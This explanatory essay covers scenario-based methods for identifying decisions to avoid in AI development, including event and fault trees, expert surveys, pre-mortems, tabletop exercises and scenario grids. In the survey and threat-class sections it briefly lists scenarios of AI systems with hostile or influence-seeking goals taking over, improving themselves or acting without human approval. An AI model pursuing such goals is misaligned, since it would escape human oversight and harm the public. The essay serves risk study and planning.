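# Scenario-based methods for identifying decisions to avoid in AI development

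## What the method does and where it comes from

Scenario analysis is a way to plan for an uncertain future by writing out in some detail how events could unfold. In work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), it can be used to identify decisions to avoid. Analysts collect accounts of how AI development could end in serious harm, then work backwards from the harm in each one to identify the choices without which it would not have happened. Companies and governments can then consider ruling out those choices before anyone faces them.

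Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give an example short enough to show the idea. A developer releases a frontier model (one of the most capable AI systems of its time) to the public without sufficient safeguards, and the model can devise highly convincing phishing schemes, which trick people into giving away passwords or access. Attackers adapt it for cyberattacks. Existing defences do not detect the new method. The attackers then compromise critical national infrastructure, and the power grid fails across a wide area. Touzet and colleagues lay this out as an event tree, a diagram that starts from one event and splits into "yes" and "no" at each question that follows. The chance of reaching the last branch is a product:

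P(grid failure by this route) = P(release) × P(adaptation, given release) × P(no detection, given adaptation) × P(compromise, given no detection)

If the developer holds the model back until the safeguards are adequate, the first factor is zero, so the product is zero whatever the other three are. An analyst can therefore see that this pathway depends on the release without knowing how skilled the attackers are or how good the defences are. The result applies only to that pathway, though. The grid could still fail if attackers stole the model or a rival firm released a similar one.

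The other steps in the example are less useful to a planner. Adapting the model is also a decision, but the attackers make it, so a company or regulator cannot simply decide against it. The failure to detect the attack looks like a condition of the world, but it may result from a grid operator's earlier choice to leave its defences unchanged, and choosing to do nothing also counts as a decision.

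### Scenarios, forecasts and registers

From here on, a scenario is a description of a possible, but not necessarily likely, course of events. A pathway is the chain of events and conditions in a scenario that leads from a starting point to a harm. A decision to avoid is a choice, including a choice not to act, without which one or more pathways would not reach the harm.

Writers in the field use the word "scenario" inconsistently. *Defining scenario* (2018) traces this complaint to a 1991 remark that few techniques in futures studies had caused so much confusion. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI, uses the word to mean a combination of settings. One of its examples combines three dates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks) with three levels of difficulty in making such systems safe,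 giving a grid of nine scenarios. A planner can test a policy against each cell of the grid, but a cell contains no sequence of events, so an analyst cannot trace backwards from it until someone writes the story that leads there. Touzet and colleagues use the word to mean a logically ordered chain from one hazard to one harm. The chain must include the initiating hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order, the places where a safeguard may succeed or fail, and the final harm. They count human actions among the intermediate events, and most decisions to avoid appear there or at the very start of the chain.

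Forecasters, by contrast, estimate how likely something is. Scenario work and forecasting support each other, since a scenario can show which questions deserve a forecast, but scenarios themselves are poor forecasts. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) find little evidence that the scenarios organisations develop occur, and advise against relying on them as predictions. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that even the most probable scenario is unlikely to happen as written.

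A risk register is a ranked list of dangers. The UK's National Risk Register places each one on a grid of likelihood and impact. An entry may also have a description, but its position on the grid doesn't show how the danger would come about or who could have stopped it. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of pandemic influenza, which topped the UK register from 2008 to 2020. The danger was ranked roughly correctly, but the preparations failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the infection, which was the defining feature of COVID-19.

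### Risk as three questions

Much of the vocabulary comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. For these two risk consultants, an analyst who studies risk is trying to envision how the future will turn out under some course of action "(or inaction)", and has three questions to answer: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each row of the resulting table is a triplet of scenario, probability and damage, and the risk is the whole table:

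R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick reject defining risk as probability times consequence, because the multiplication equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They prefer to sort the rows by damage and add up the probabilities from the worst row upwards, so that Pᵢ = pᵢ + pᵢ₊₁ + … + p_N is the chance of damage at least as bad as xᵢ. Plotted against damage, these sums form a "risk curve". Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still cites their definition for the practice of computing both the probability and the consequences of each failure scenario.

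An analyst looking for decisions to avoid works mainly with the first column. If three rows of the table all depend on the same unsafeguarded release, a developer who rules out that release removes those rows and lowers the risk curve by their share. The analyst can identify the rows without filling in the second column, but would need it to work out how much the curve drops and so whether the drop justifies giving up the release.

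Kaplan and Garrick also answer an objection that critics raised to the Reactor Safety Study, the large US assessment of nuclear power plants in the 1970s. The critics argued that any list of scenarios is finite while reality is not, and that the scenarios nobody had thought of were the ones to worry about. Kaplan and Garrick accept this but deny that it is enough reason not to build reactors, because any alternative needs its own risk analysis, which would also be incomplete. The same reasoning applies to AI. Withholding a model is also a course of action, and an honest analyst writes out the scenarios that follow from it too.

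They fix this by adding one more row, N + 1, for everything not otherwise on the list, and asking what probability the evidence supports for it. That evidence always includes the fact that nothing in the row has happened yet, since anything that had happened would have its own row. This is a reasonable way to account for unlisted scenarios in a total. It helps much less with finding decisions to avoid, because the extra row can hold a probability but has no story in which to find a choice. If the set has an omitted pathway, meaning a real route to harm that is missing from it, the decisions along that pathway are missed too.

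### Older methods behind it

People have written such stories for planners since the Cold War. Mitchell, in *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist*, describes a group decision tool that emerged after the Second World War and that Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, refined. Kahn's subject in the 1950s was nuclear war, of which there were almost no cases to study. He cofounded the Hudson Institute in 1961, and its *The Use of Scenarios* recommends scenarios partly as artificial "case histories" that make up for the shortage of real ones. It adds that a fairly extensive scenario can give the analyst a feeling for "the branching points dependent upon critical choices". This is close to a search for decisions, but the text proposes only exploring the branches and gives no procedure for closing one.

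Businesses adopted the technique and changed its purpose. Pierre Wack began scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in 1971, and the 1973 oil shock brought it wide attention. SRI's *Scenario planning* lists Shell among the users of SRI's own version, but SRI is a research institute that sold the service, so it is partly crediting itself. Shell's planners used scenarios mainly to change how managers thought about the world outside the company, and only then turned to strategy. When AI risk analysts write for AI companies, they cannot treat the events in a scenario as external to the companies, because the companies' own decisions are among those events.

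The method's practice of reasoning backward from a bad outcome comes from reactor safety. In a fault tree, an engineer puts the failure at the top and works down to the combinations of events that could cause it, whereas an event tree runs forward from a single starting event. Koessler and Schuett draw the same distinction among the techniques they recommend to AI companies. Scenario analysis usually reasons forward, while in the simpler "fishbone" method a group starts from an undesired event and keeps asking why or how it might occur until the answers stop being useful.

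Backcasting also works backwards, but it starts from a desired future and identifies the policies that would lead there. John Robinson coined the term in 1982 for energy policy, crediting the idea to Amory Lovins's work of the 1970s, and Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, proposed using it for changes over 20 to 100 years. A planner trying to reach a goal needs only one route, but every step on it has to succeed. A planner trying to prevent a harm has to block every route to it, though stopping one necessary step is enough to block each route.

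Convergence Analysis argues against starting from harms, on the grounds that a strategy for reaching one good outcome is more straightforward to design than a strategy for avoiding a whole set of bad ones. It calls for more work on "theories of victory", descriptions of how a catastrophe might be averted, and says far less has been published on these than on threats. The argument is strong when there are many routes to harm and they have little in common. When several routes depend on the same release or omission, avoiding that one decision blocks all of them, and working backward from harms can identify such a decision where a list of good outcomes would not.

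### Why AI invites it, and the main objection

AI, like Kahn's subject, has few relevant past cases. Databases of AI incidents exist, but Koessler and Schuett write that catastrophic risks from AI have never materialised and most likely will not do so twice, although some of their causes might recur. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the assessment of new medicines. A regulator who fears that a drug will damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and how serious it is, and mainly needs to estimate its probability at a given dose. Many of the possible harms from frontier AI have neither occurred nor been imagined, so analysts have no settled list of events to assign probabilities to.

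Insurers have faced a milder form of the problem. Carpenter and colleagues quote a request in which the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the southwest. No such attack had taken place, but the detail gave each insurer a specific event to price.

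The parties also disagree about probabilities. Mengesha and colleagues report that expert timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude, and Convergence Analysis points to a forecasting tournament in which AI specialists and skilled generalist forecasters debated the risk of extinction from AI for months without converging. Official procedures can leave out such uncertain risks altogether. The assessment behind the UK register excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 years, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. Kaplan and Garrick would not accept scarce data as a reason for giving no probability, because they treat probability as a degree of belief, which is all people have to use when data are scarce. Each expert can therefore state a number, but the experts may still disagree. A method that starts by identifying what a harm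 depends on can at least begin before they agree on its probability.

Some of the choices are also hard to reverse. For example, once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot recall the copies. Waiting to see what happens is a poor way to learn about such decisions.

One objection to these methods is that a plausible story is not evidence. The Hudson Institute text addresses a version of this objection, that scenarios may be so far from reality that they mislead. It replies that nobody is using scenarios to predict, that critics cannot be sure what an unknown future excludes, and that any fault lies with particular scenarios, not with the method. This is a fair defence of using scenarios to stretch the imagination, but it is too weak here, because an analyst who names a decision to avoid is asking somebody to give something up because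 of a story. The text itself admits that plausibility is unreliable, since many sequences of events seem plausible now only because they happened. Readers also take in a story as a whole, but its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If each of four steps has an even chance, given the ones before, the chance that all four happen is about 6 percent.

A pathway by itself can show only that, if its causal links hold, the harm could not have occurred by that route without a particular choice. Checking those links takes tests of AI systems, records of incidents and expert judgement about each step. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat scenarios and estimates as two parts of one task, because both are needed, scenarios to complete the picture of risk and estimates to support real trade-offs. Carpenter and colleagues would also divide the work between two groups, with one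 writing the scenarios and another, made up of insurance underwriters, estimating their probabilities and losses.

### The steps in order

1. Analysts collect pathways from predictors (specialists, forecasters, members of the public or language models) through surveys, interviews or exercises such as the pre-mortem, in which a group imagines that a plan has failed and explains why.
2. They combine the separate stories into one causal model, often with the logic of a fault tree, so that an event common to several pathways appears once.
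3. They find the decision nodes, the points in the model whose value somebody chooses, and work out which of these the harm cannot do without.
4. They choose which decisions to recommend against, comparing the pathways that each refusal would close with what it would cost, usually without agreed probabilities.
5. A company or a government acts on the result, for instance by adopting a rule, setting a condition for release or preparing a response.

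The later steps can use only the scenarios that the first step produces. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) acknowledges that nobody can model every scenario, but argues that the chosen ones must represent a large enough part of the possible risks before anyone bases a go or no-go decision on them. If most predictors share an assumption, even a large number of their pathways may not meet that standard.

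## How pathways are collected from experts and others

An elicitation is a set procedure for getting judgments from predictors, and its design largely determines what material an analyst gets. Some elicitations ask people to assign numbers to a list of dangers, while others ask them to write a story from scratch. A search for decisions to avoid depends on the stories, but two substantial surveys of AI risk specialists, from 2020 and 2025, yielded mostly numbers.

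### Surveys and Delphi panels

In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent an online survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable and permanent loss of humanity's future. They then said how likely it was that each of five scenarios had been the cause:

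- a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world;
- several AI systems, which training has accidentally taught to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough;
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future;
- a war breaks out that would not have been catastrophic without developments in AI;
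- somebody deliberately misuses AI.

A sixth option covered everything else.

The median answer for each of the five scenarios lay between 10 and 12.5 percent, but hardly anyone thought all five mattered about equally. Nearly all respondents (96 percent) gave at least one scenario a probability of 10 percent or less, and every scenario was given 70 percent or more by at least one respondent. Respondents also had little confidence in their own answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

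"Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20 percent. Some respondents described what they had in mind, and most of those scenarios had no public write-up. The option combines many scenarios, so its higher median is not very surprising. Even so, an analyst who had built a scenario set from the five published stories in 2020 would have left out scenarios that researchers in the field took seriously. The answers predate ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest. Opinions were already changing then, with 69 percent of respondents saying they had lowered their estimate for the first scenario since entering the field.

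A Delphi panel is a survey run in several rounds. Participants answer anonymously, read what the others answered and why, and may then revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with senior colleagues, and sharing reasons can resolve disagreements caused only by a misread definition.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. According to MIT's plain-language account of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, government policymakers and risk managers from financial firms. The experts worked from 24 categories in the AI Risk Repository, an MIT catalogue that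 sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, and did not propose risks of their own. They rated only the categories they knew about, so each rating is based on answers from 34 to 163 people.

Each expert distributed 100 points per category across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk. The table shows the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm for the five categories with the highest expected severity.

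| Risk category | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing between developers or states) | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 categories reached at least 10 percent. These figures are high partly because of how catastrophe was defined. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would more than $100 billion in financial losses, a much lower threshold. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths have produced far smaller numbers.

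The larger difficulty is that a rating, like a place on a risk register, doesn't describe how the harm would happen. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have pictured different causal pathways to the same level of harm. "Weapons and cyberattacks", for instance, covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone attacker with off-the-shelf tools. Two experts could each give it 20 percent with different cases in mind, and the choices that would prevent one case would do little to prevent the other. The researchers also kept their description of the mitigations short, to avoid anchoring people on figures that meant little to them, and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. The fall of about ten points for competitive dynamics therefore indicates that the panel thinks some policy would help, but not which one.

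The panel came closer to identifying decisions when it rated how responsible different actors are for each risk. Developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies (governments, regulators and those who set standards) received median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 across nearly all categories, while users and the affected public mostly got 2 or 3. The study counted causal influence as part of responsibility, including whether an actor's failure to act allows the harm to happen, which is very nearly the definition of a decision to avoid. But each expert gave a single rating that also covered obligation and capability, so a 5 for governments may mean only that they ought to act.

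The written reasons contain some of what the ratings lack. One expert rated developers as primarily responsible because they choose a model's design and default settings, a reason that at least identifies a choice and who makes it. An analyst who wanted pathways from a Delphi panel could make such reasons the main product. The panel would answer an open question in the first round, then criticise and extend the answers in later rounds. This would be slower than rating a finished list and would probably have to cover fewer risks.

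### The pre-mortem

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked people to take the catastrophe as given. Psychologists have studied how this assumption affects the explanations people give, mostly in connection with the pre-mortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. The leader tells the team to assume the plan has failed, and each member privately writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They then read the reasons out one at a time, starting with the project manager, who later uses the full list to strengthen the plan. In one of Klein's cases, a team was building software for military air-campaign planners, and a member who had been silent until then said it would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved this but had been reluctant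 to mention it.

*The premortem*, an online chapter on the technique, calls the academic literature thin. Klein's article cites a single study, by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989). They found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Certainty mattered more than whether the event was in the past or the future. People wrote longer explanations for events described as certain and relied more on specific episodes.

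This suggests that, for anyone collecting AI pathways, "the power grid has failed; explain how" is a better prompt than "could AI cause the grid to fail?", and that framing the question as a look back from 2035 adds less. The specific episodes are the more useful part of the finding because, unlike a general cause such as "commercial pressure", an episode can contain someone's decision.

Klein's article describes Mitchell, Russo and Pennington's result as a 30 percent gain in the ability to "correctly identify" reasons for future outcomes. *The premortem* points out that their study did not assess whether the extra reasons were any good.

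Later experiments measured more than the number of reasons people gave. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak and assigned them to five conditions. The pre-mortem group, who imagined that the plan had failed, lost about twice as much confidence in it as the groups who listed pros and cons or only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, the pre-mortem group also regained the most confidence. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students had been overconfident, and confidence may have recovered because the solutions were good or only because proposing them was reassuring.

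The best evidence that a pre-mortem improves the content of the list comes from Gallop and Bischoff (2016). They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six, trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem, and gave them 45 minutes to examine a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. Senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan. Because the scenario came from a real project, the judges could also check the lists against what had gone wrong there, which nobody can yet do for the worst AI harms. The pre-mortem teams were better at naming the serious problems that the people on the original project had missed.

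*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) found that people who did a pre-mortem blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, than on their own skill or effort, especially compared with people who had imagined success. This side effect bears directly on decisions to avoid. Those who did a pre-mortem also became less confident, but they were no more likely than the others to do anything to improve their results. In the three studies and a pilot, a total of 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams.

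Analysts can't identify a decision to avoid from a cause that no one controls. If staff at an AI company also tend to blame outside causes when they imagine their own release going wrong, they may write about hackers and reckless competitors and leave out their managers' decision to shorten the safety tests. The participants in these studies were individuals with small personal stakes, so the results are a reason for caution but don't show that companies behave this way. A facilitator could guard against the problem by asking, for each outside cause, which of the company's earlier choices left it exposed.

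None of these experiments shows that people who list more reasons go on to make better decisions. Gallop and Bischoff come closest, with better lists and better proposed changes, but a proposed change is not yet a decision that someone carries out. A pre-mortem takes little effort and produces more candidate pathways, but it needs a plan to start from, which usually belongs to one organisation. Companies and governments that each examine only their own plans can easily miss pathways that involve interactions between them.

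### Role-play and tabletop exercises

Tabletop exercises can bring several organisations into one story, because participants take on different roles and decide together how to respond to a crisis that the organisers present. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, runs a series called "Day After AGI", in which players face a crisis caused by artificial general intelligence or by progress towards it. Around the time of the series' first report, in October 2025, RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Girven, a member of the RAND team, says players had spent more than 1,400 hours in the exercises, which at two hours a session is about 13 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* gives a later total of "hundreds" of simulations.

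The first report, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), covers six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players acting as senior US officials first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading US company claims that it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the players recommend a course of action to the president.

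Players often called for capital investment in AI companies and looser energy regulation. They also identified ways to give the companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. The rest of their advice depended on what they feared. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the lead over China in return for an understanding with it. Players' advice also depended on how they defined AGI, because the definition affected how much time they thought they had. Those who expected the first to reach AGI to gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant cutting short the government's normal procedures.

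An analyst who searched these recommendations for decisions to avoid would get two contradictory lists, because one group of players thinks accelerating is the mistake and the other thinks holding back is. The exercise can't settle which group is right, but it shows that their disagreement depends on whether being first brings a lasting advantage and how that advantage compares with the danger of the technology itself. An analyst can take that question to people who study it, which a table of averaged ratings wouldn't allow.

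Leaving the government without people who can check a company's claim to have built AGI until the company makes that claim is an omission that the runs more clearly suggest as a candidate decision to avoid. In both turns of Two Moonshots, the players had to judge technical claims, first about China's timetable and then about the company's system, and they wanted a government able to assess such claims quickly. Girven lists credible technical verification among the needs that recurred across the six runs.

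The summary by Predd and colleagues doesn't list any choices that players regretted, which would be useful to know. A two-hour session with two turns leaves little time for a recommendation to go wrong. Organisers could collect some of this information by using the last ten minutes to ask players which earlier decision, by anybody, they would undo.

The answers might well point to decisions made before the exercise began. RAND's designers write the events that lead to each crisis, and the players decide only what comes after. When Two Moonshots opens, China has already committed itself. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report running the Viral Uplift scenario ten times with 119 participants. Its crisis follows the accidental release of a virus that an AI model helped to create, so any choice about who could use that model, and with what safeguards, comes before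 the players' part begins. The roles also limit which decisions the exercise can identify. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the Robot Insurgency scenario, in which players again form a committee of the president's most senior security advisers. Industry leaders take part in the series, but a session built around such a committee mostly yields choices that belong to the US government. To learn what an AI company might do wrong, the organisers would have to let somebody play the company and start the scenario earlier.

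### Stories from the public

The participants so far have mostly been specialists or officials, which is the usual pattern. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a systematic review, describes anticipating risks from new technology as traditionally "an expert-heavy endeavor". A few researchers have asked other people to write scenarios, with enough participants to compare the results with expert lists.

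Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, recruited 156 residents of European Union countries in equal groups of news consumers, technology developers and "content creators" such as journalists and copywriters. Each participant had to write a story of about 300 words, set where they lived, five years in the future, in which generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) harms the news environment. The story needed a setting, a plot and characters with motives. The main character had to come from the writer's own group, because people in an earlier trial had struggled to write about roles they did not know. The researchers paid each participant £11, and paid £2 more to those who wrote the best tenth of the stories. They discarded 20 stories that strayed from the subject and 17 that a language model had probably written, which left 119.

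The researchers sorted the harms into ten themes, from job losses to political manipulation, and compared these with published expert frameworks. Much of the content overlapped. The writers' additions were mostly about the economic position of people who work in news and the moral trade-offs that come with it. In one story, a journalist called Alejandro has to choose between an AI tool that may be quite unreliable and doing his own research, which would take more time and effort. In an expert framework, this would be classified as misinformation. The story also shows why a conscientious person might make the harmful choice, which suggests that an employer's deadlines and budgets belong in the pathway.

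News consumers wrote more about well-being and whether they could trust what they read, content creators about the quality of journalism, and technology developers about security. All three groups wrote about disinformation and threats to jobs, which Kieslich and colleagues attribute to the public debate those subjects already get. No story mentioned the environmental harms of AI, which several expert frameworks include. The instructions directed participants towards news, so this omission may reflect the task as much as the participants' own concerns. Most participants were also white and well educated, which limits how much of the public they can represent.

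After collecting the stories, the researchers described a rule, based on the draft EU AI Act, that would force people to disclose any use of generative AI, and asked each participant whether it would change their scenario. Anyone collecting pathways could use this question as a rough test of whether the harm depends on the absence of disclosure. Among technology developers, 44 percent expected the rule to be highly effective, compared with 39 percent of news consumers and 34 percent of content creators. Another 29 percent of the content creators thought it would have no effect. Sceptics in all the groups objected that readers would ignore the labels and that malicious actors would not comply. A few said that the events would change but the ending would be the same. This answer is particularly useful because it reveals a second route to the harm that the rule leaves open.

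For a later study, *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) asked 106 people in the United States to write stories about personal chatbots. This time the stories could describe good or bad effects, and each writer had to explain why those effects mattered to them. Kieslich and colleagues wanted to find harms that matter only to small groups, and they argue that experts have their own biases and that developers tend to be too optimistic about what they build. The explanations also give an idea of what people would be sorry to lose if a decision were ruled out.

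*Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) extends the participatory approach from harms to remedies. Each remedy pairs a stakeholder with an action they should take. For example, news publishers might have to give readers a tool that identifies articles written by AI. Reversing a pair gives a candidate decision to avoid, such as a publisher's decision not to provide the tool. The paper's reason for including lay people is that they know their own circumstances and can fill in what experts overlook.

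That case seems well supported for news and chatbots, which the participants use or work with. It is harder to make for pathways that involve a weapons laboratory or the inside of an AI company, where few members of the public have any experience. People who would be affected might still contribute the last part of such a pathway. For example, a nurse or an electrician may know better than an AI researcher what happens in a hospital when the power fails.

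### Language models as scenario writers

In their 2023 study, Kieslich and colleagues took several steps to exclude stories written by language models. They disabled pasting, ran each story through a detector, and flagged anyone who had read the instructions or written the story suspiciously fast. They also read the stories for a structure that ChatGPT had often repeated when they gave it the same instructions. That pattern was an informal observation about the ChatGPT of 2023, and current models may well vary their structure more. Similar structure is still a concern for analysts, because a thousand stories that share one structure may contain only one pathway.

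Other researchers have since used models to write the stories. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) includes a prompt for a story of about 300 words, set in the United States in 2029, about harm from generative AI in news media. The format is close to the one Kieslich and colleagues gave their participants, with a setting, characters and a plot. The prompt forbids closing lessons and characters who reflect on the meaning of events, so that readers can interpret the events themselves.

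One large difference from the human task is that the researchers fill in the prompt's blanks for a theme and a specific type of impact before the model starts. The model therefore invents the people and events but does not choose the harm. This is a sensible way to get many illustrations of known harms, and some may reach the harm by a route nobody had considered. It cannot be expected to produce a kind of harm missing from the researchers' list.

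*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) adds a second step, in which the model is prompted to rewrite its story as if certain measures had become law, such as the requirement on publishers to provide tools for spotting AI-written articles. This produces a pair of stories, one with the measure and one without. Kieslich and colleagues asked their participants for much the same comparison, but a model can produce it for a long list of measures with little effort.

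If the harm disappears from the second version in such a pair, the model has produced a plausible story in which the measure works, but the causal claim still needs checking. If the harm remains, the instructions may be the reason. The first prompt requests a story that "does not attempt to resolve" the harm, and the second forbids solutions, so a model that follows both closely might keep the harm even where the measure would have prevented it. An analyst could check this by running the rewriting prompt with a measure that obviously removes the harm, such as a complete ban on the system in the story, and seeing whether the harm disappears.

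The number of stories is a poor measure of their variety. A fairer comparison would give people and a model the same instructions, let both choose the harm, and have coders sort all the stories by pathway without knowing who wrote which. The analyst could then count the pathways that appear only in the model's stories and those that appear only in the human ones. The second count matters more to anyone considering replacing the human participants, because it estimates how many pathways the scenario set would lose.

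## How separate stories become a causal model

Surveys, exercises and writing tasks usually produce many stories about some dangers and few about others. A model built from all of them would be uneven in the same way, so the analyst first has to choose a set of scenarios.

### Choosing the set

Mengesha and colleagues illustrate the problem with the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's National Planning Scenarios from the mid-2000s, 12 of which, out of 15, concerned terrorism. Officials used the scenarios to work out what the country needed to be able to do in an emergency. A measure that helps only against terrorists could be useful in up to 80 percent of them, and one that helps against everything except terrorism in at most 20 percent. Neither figure reflects how likely terrorism was. As Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge, when planners give every scenario the same weight, the mix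 of scenarios determines how much each kind of emergency counts. The planners may still believe they have avoided judging likelihood.

A causal model is less sensitive to repetition than a count of stories, because twelve versions of one route become a single branch, but gaps in the set of stories affect it just as much. The branch that twelve stories describe will also be more detailed than the others, so an analyst will find more choices there, even if the important ones are elsewhere.

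To avoid this, Mengesha and colleagues fixed three yes-or-no questions in advance for each of four classes of threat. Within each class, they looked for a scenario to match each of the eight possible combinations of answers.

| Threat class | The three questions |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is the capability in few hands? Is the harm tangible? Has an AI system begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does somebody intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised to use the capability this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
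| AI and biology | Does somebody intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised to use the capability this way? Is the capability in few hands? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Does somebody intend the outcome? Is the capability in few hands? Does the AI act without human approval? |

An analyst can place the collected stories in such a grid and see which cells are empty. Stories about criminal hackers, for example, don't fill the cell for an unintended attack by an autonomous system that only one company has. Four classes with eight cells each would make 32 scenarios, but the team counts 28 in one place and 29 in another, so at least three combinations seem to have no scenario. A cell may be empty because the combination makes no sense or because nobody has thought of a story for it yet.

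The grid doesn't remove bias, and its designers accept that another team would have chosen different dimensions. A set of stories can be balanced on all three questions and still be lopsided on a fourth, such as whether a company or a government makes the fatal mistake. Two other rules also affect the result: the team kept the more severe story when several fitted a cell, and where possible they preferred scenarios with a clear trigger or a tangible harm.

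CFG, a European think tank, used a larger grid for its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025). Its team listed 25 factors and kept nine that mattered to policy and were as causally independent as possible. One was whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. Another was whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have agreed to binding limits on AI development. Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios.

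A lot depends on which combinations the team discards. It ruled out an escalating AI race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because it thought governments would probably not make AI a security priority without such automation. This one belief about how governments behave removed 128 combinations, a quarter of the total, by excluding one pairing of answers to two of the nine questions.

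CFG also left out futures in which powerful models with public weights exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered misuse more relevant to policy, though it did not think these futures unlikely. This is reasonable in a briefing for policymakers, but it makes the set less useful for finding decisions to avoid. An analyst would want to compare a future in which weights are published and harm follows with one in which weights are published and no harm follows, to learn whether the harm depends on publication or on something that happened alongside it. CFG published its reasons, so readers can disagree with a particular rule and put the missing futures back.

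### Cutting a story into events

After choosing the set of stories, the analyst reduces each one to the events that matter. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) does this for six kinds of risk, describing each as a hazard, an event and a consequence before tracing the steps between them. For cyberattacks, the hazard is a model with offensive cyber capabilities, the event is an attack, and the consequences include damage to critical infrastructure. Chin calls the capability a hazard because it can cause harm but doesn't always, as defenders can use the same model to strengthen their systems. In the scenario, a developer builds and deploys the model, a malicious actor uses it in an attack, and the attack causes the damage.

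The power-grid story that Touzet and colleagues tell is one case of this chain. Taken alone, it contains only ANDs, because everything in it had to happen for the story to end as it did. ORs appear when an analyst compares stories that reach the same event in different ways. Suppose that in a second story the attackers steal the model, and in a third they use a similar one from a rival firm. All three stories then continue in the same way, and an analyst could combine them into a small fault tree:

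Grid failure = attackers have a capable model AND defences miss the attack AND attackers reach the grid's controls

Attackers have a capable model = (unsafeguarded release AND adaptation) OR theft OR a rival's model

To build such a tree, the analyst checks each event in a story and drops it if the harm would still have occurred without it. For each group of causes, the analyst asks whether any one of them is enough (OR) or all are needed (AND). The finished tree contains the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the harm.

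It is easy to make mistakes at this stage. For example, Touzet and colleagues sketch a fault tree for an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election, with four causes: AI generates convincing fakes AND human oversight fails to detect them OR AI targets persuadable voters OR recommendation algorithms amplify the content. Without brackets, this has at least two readings. Either the fakes are always necessary and any of the other three causes completes the route, or amplification could destabilise the election without any fakes. A regulator who read it the first way would concentrate on the fakes, which could not be enough if the second reading were correct.

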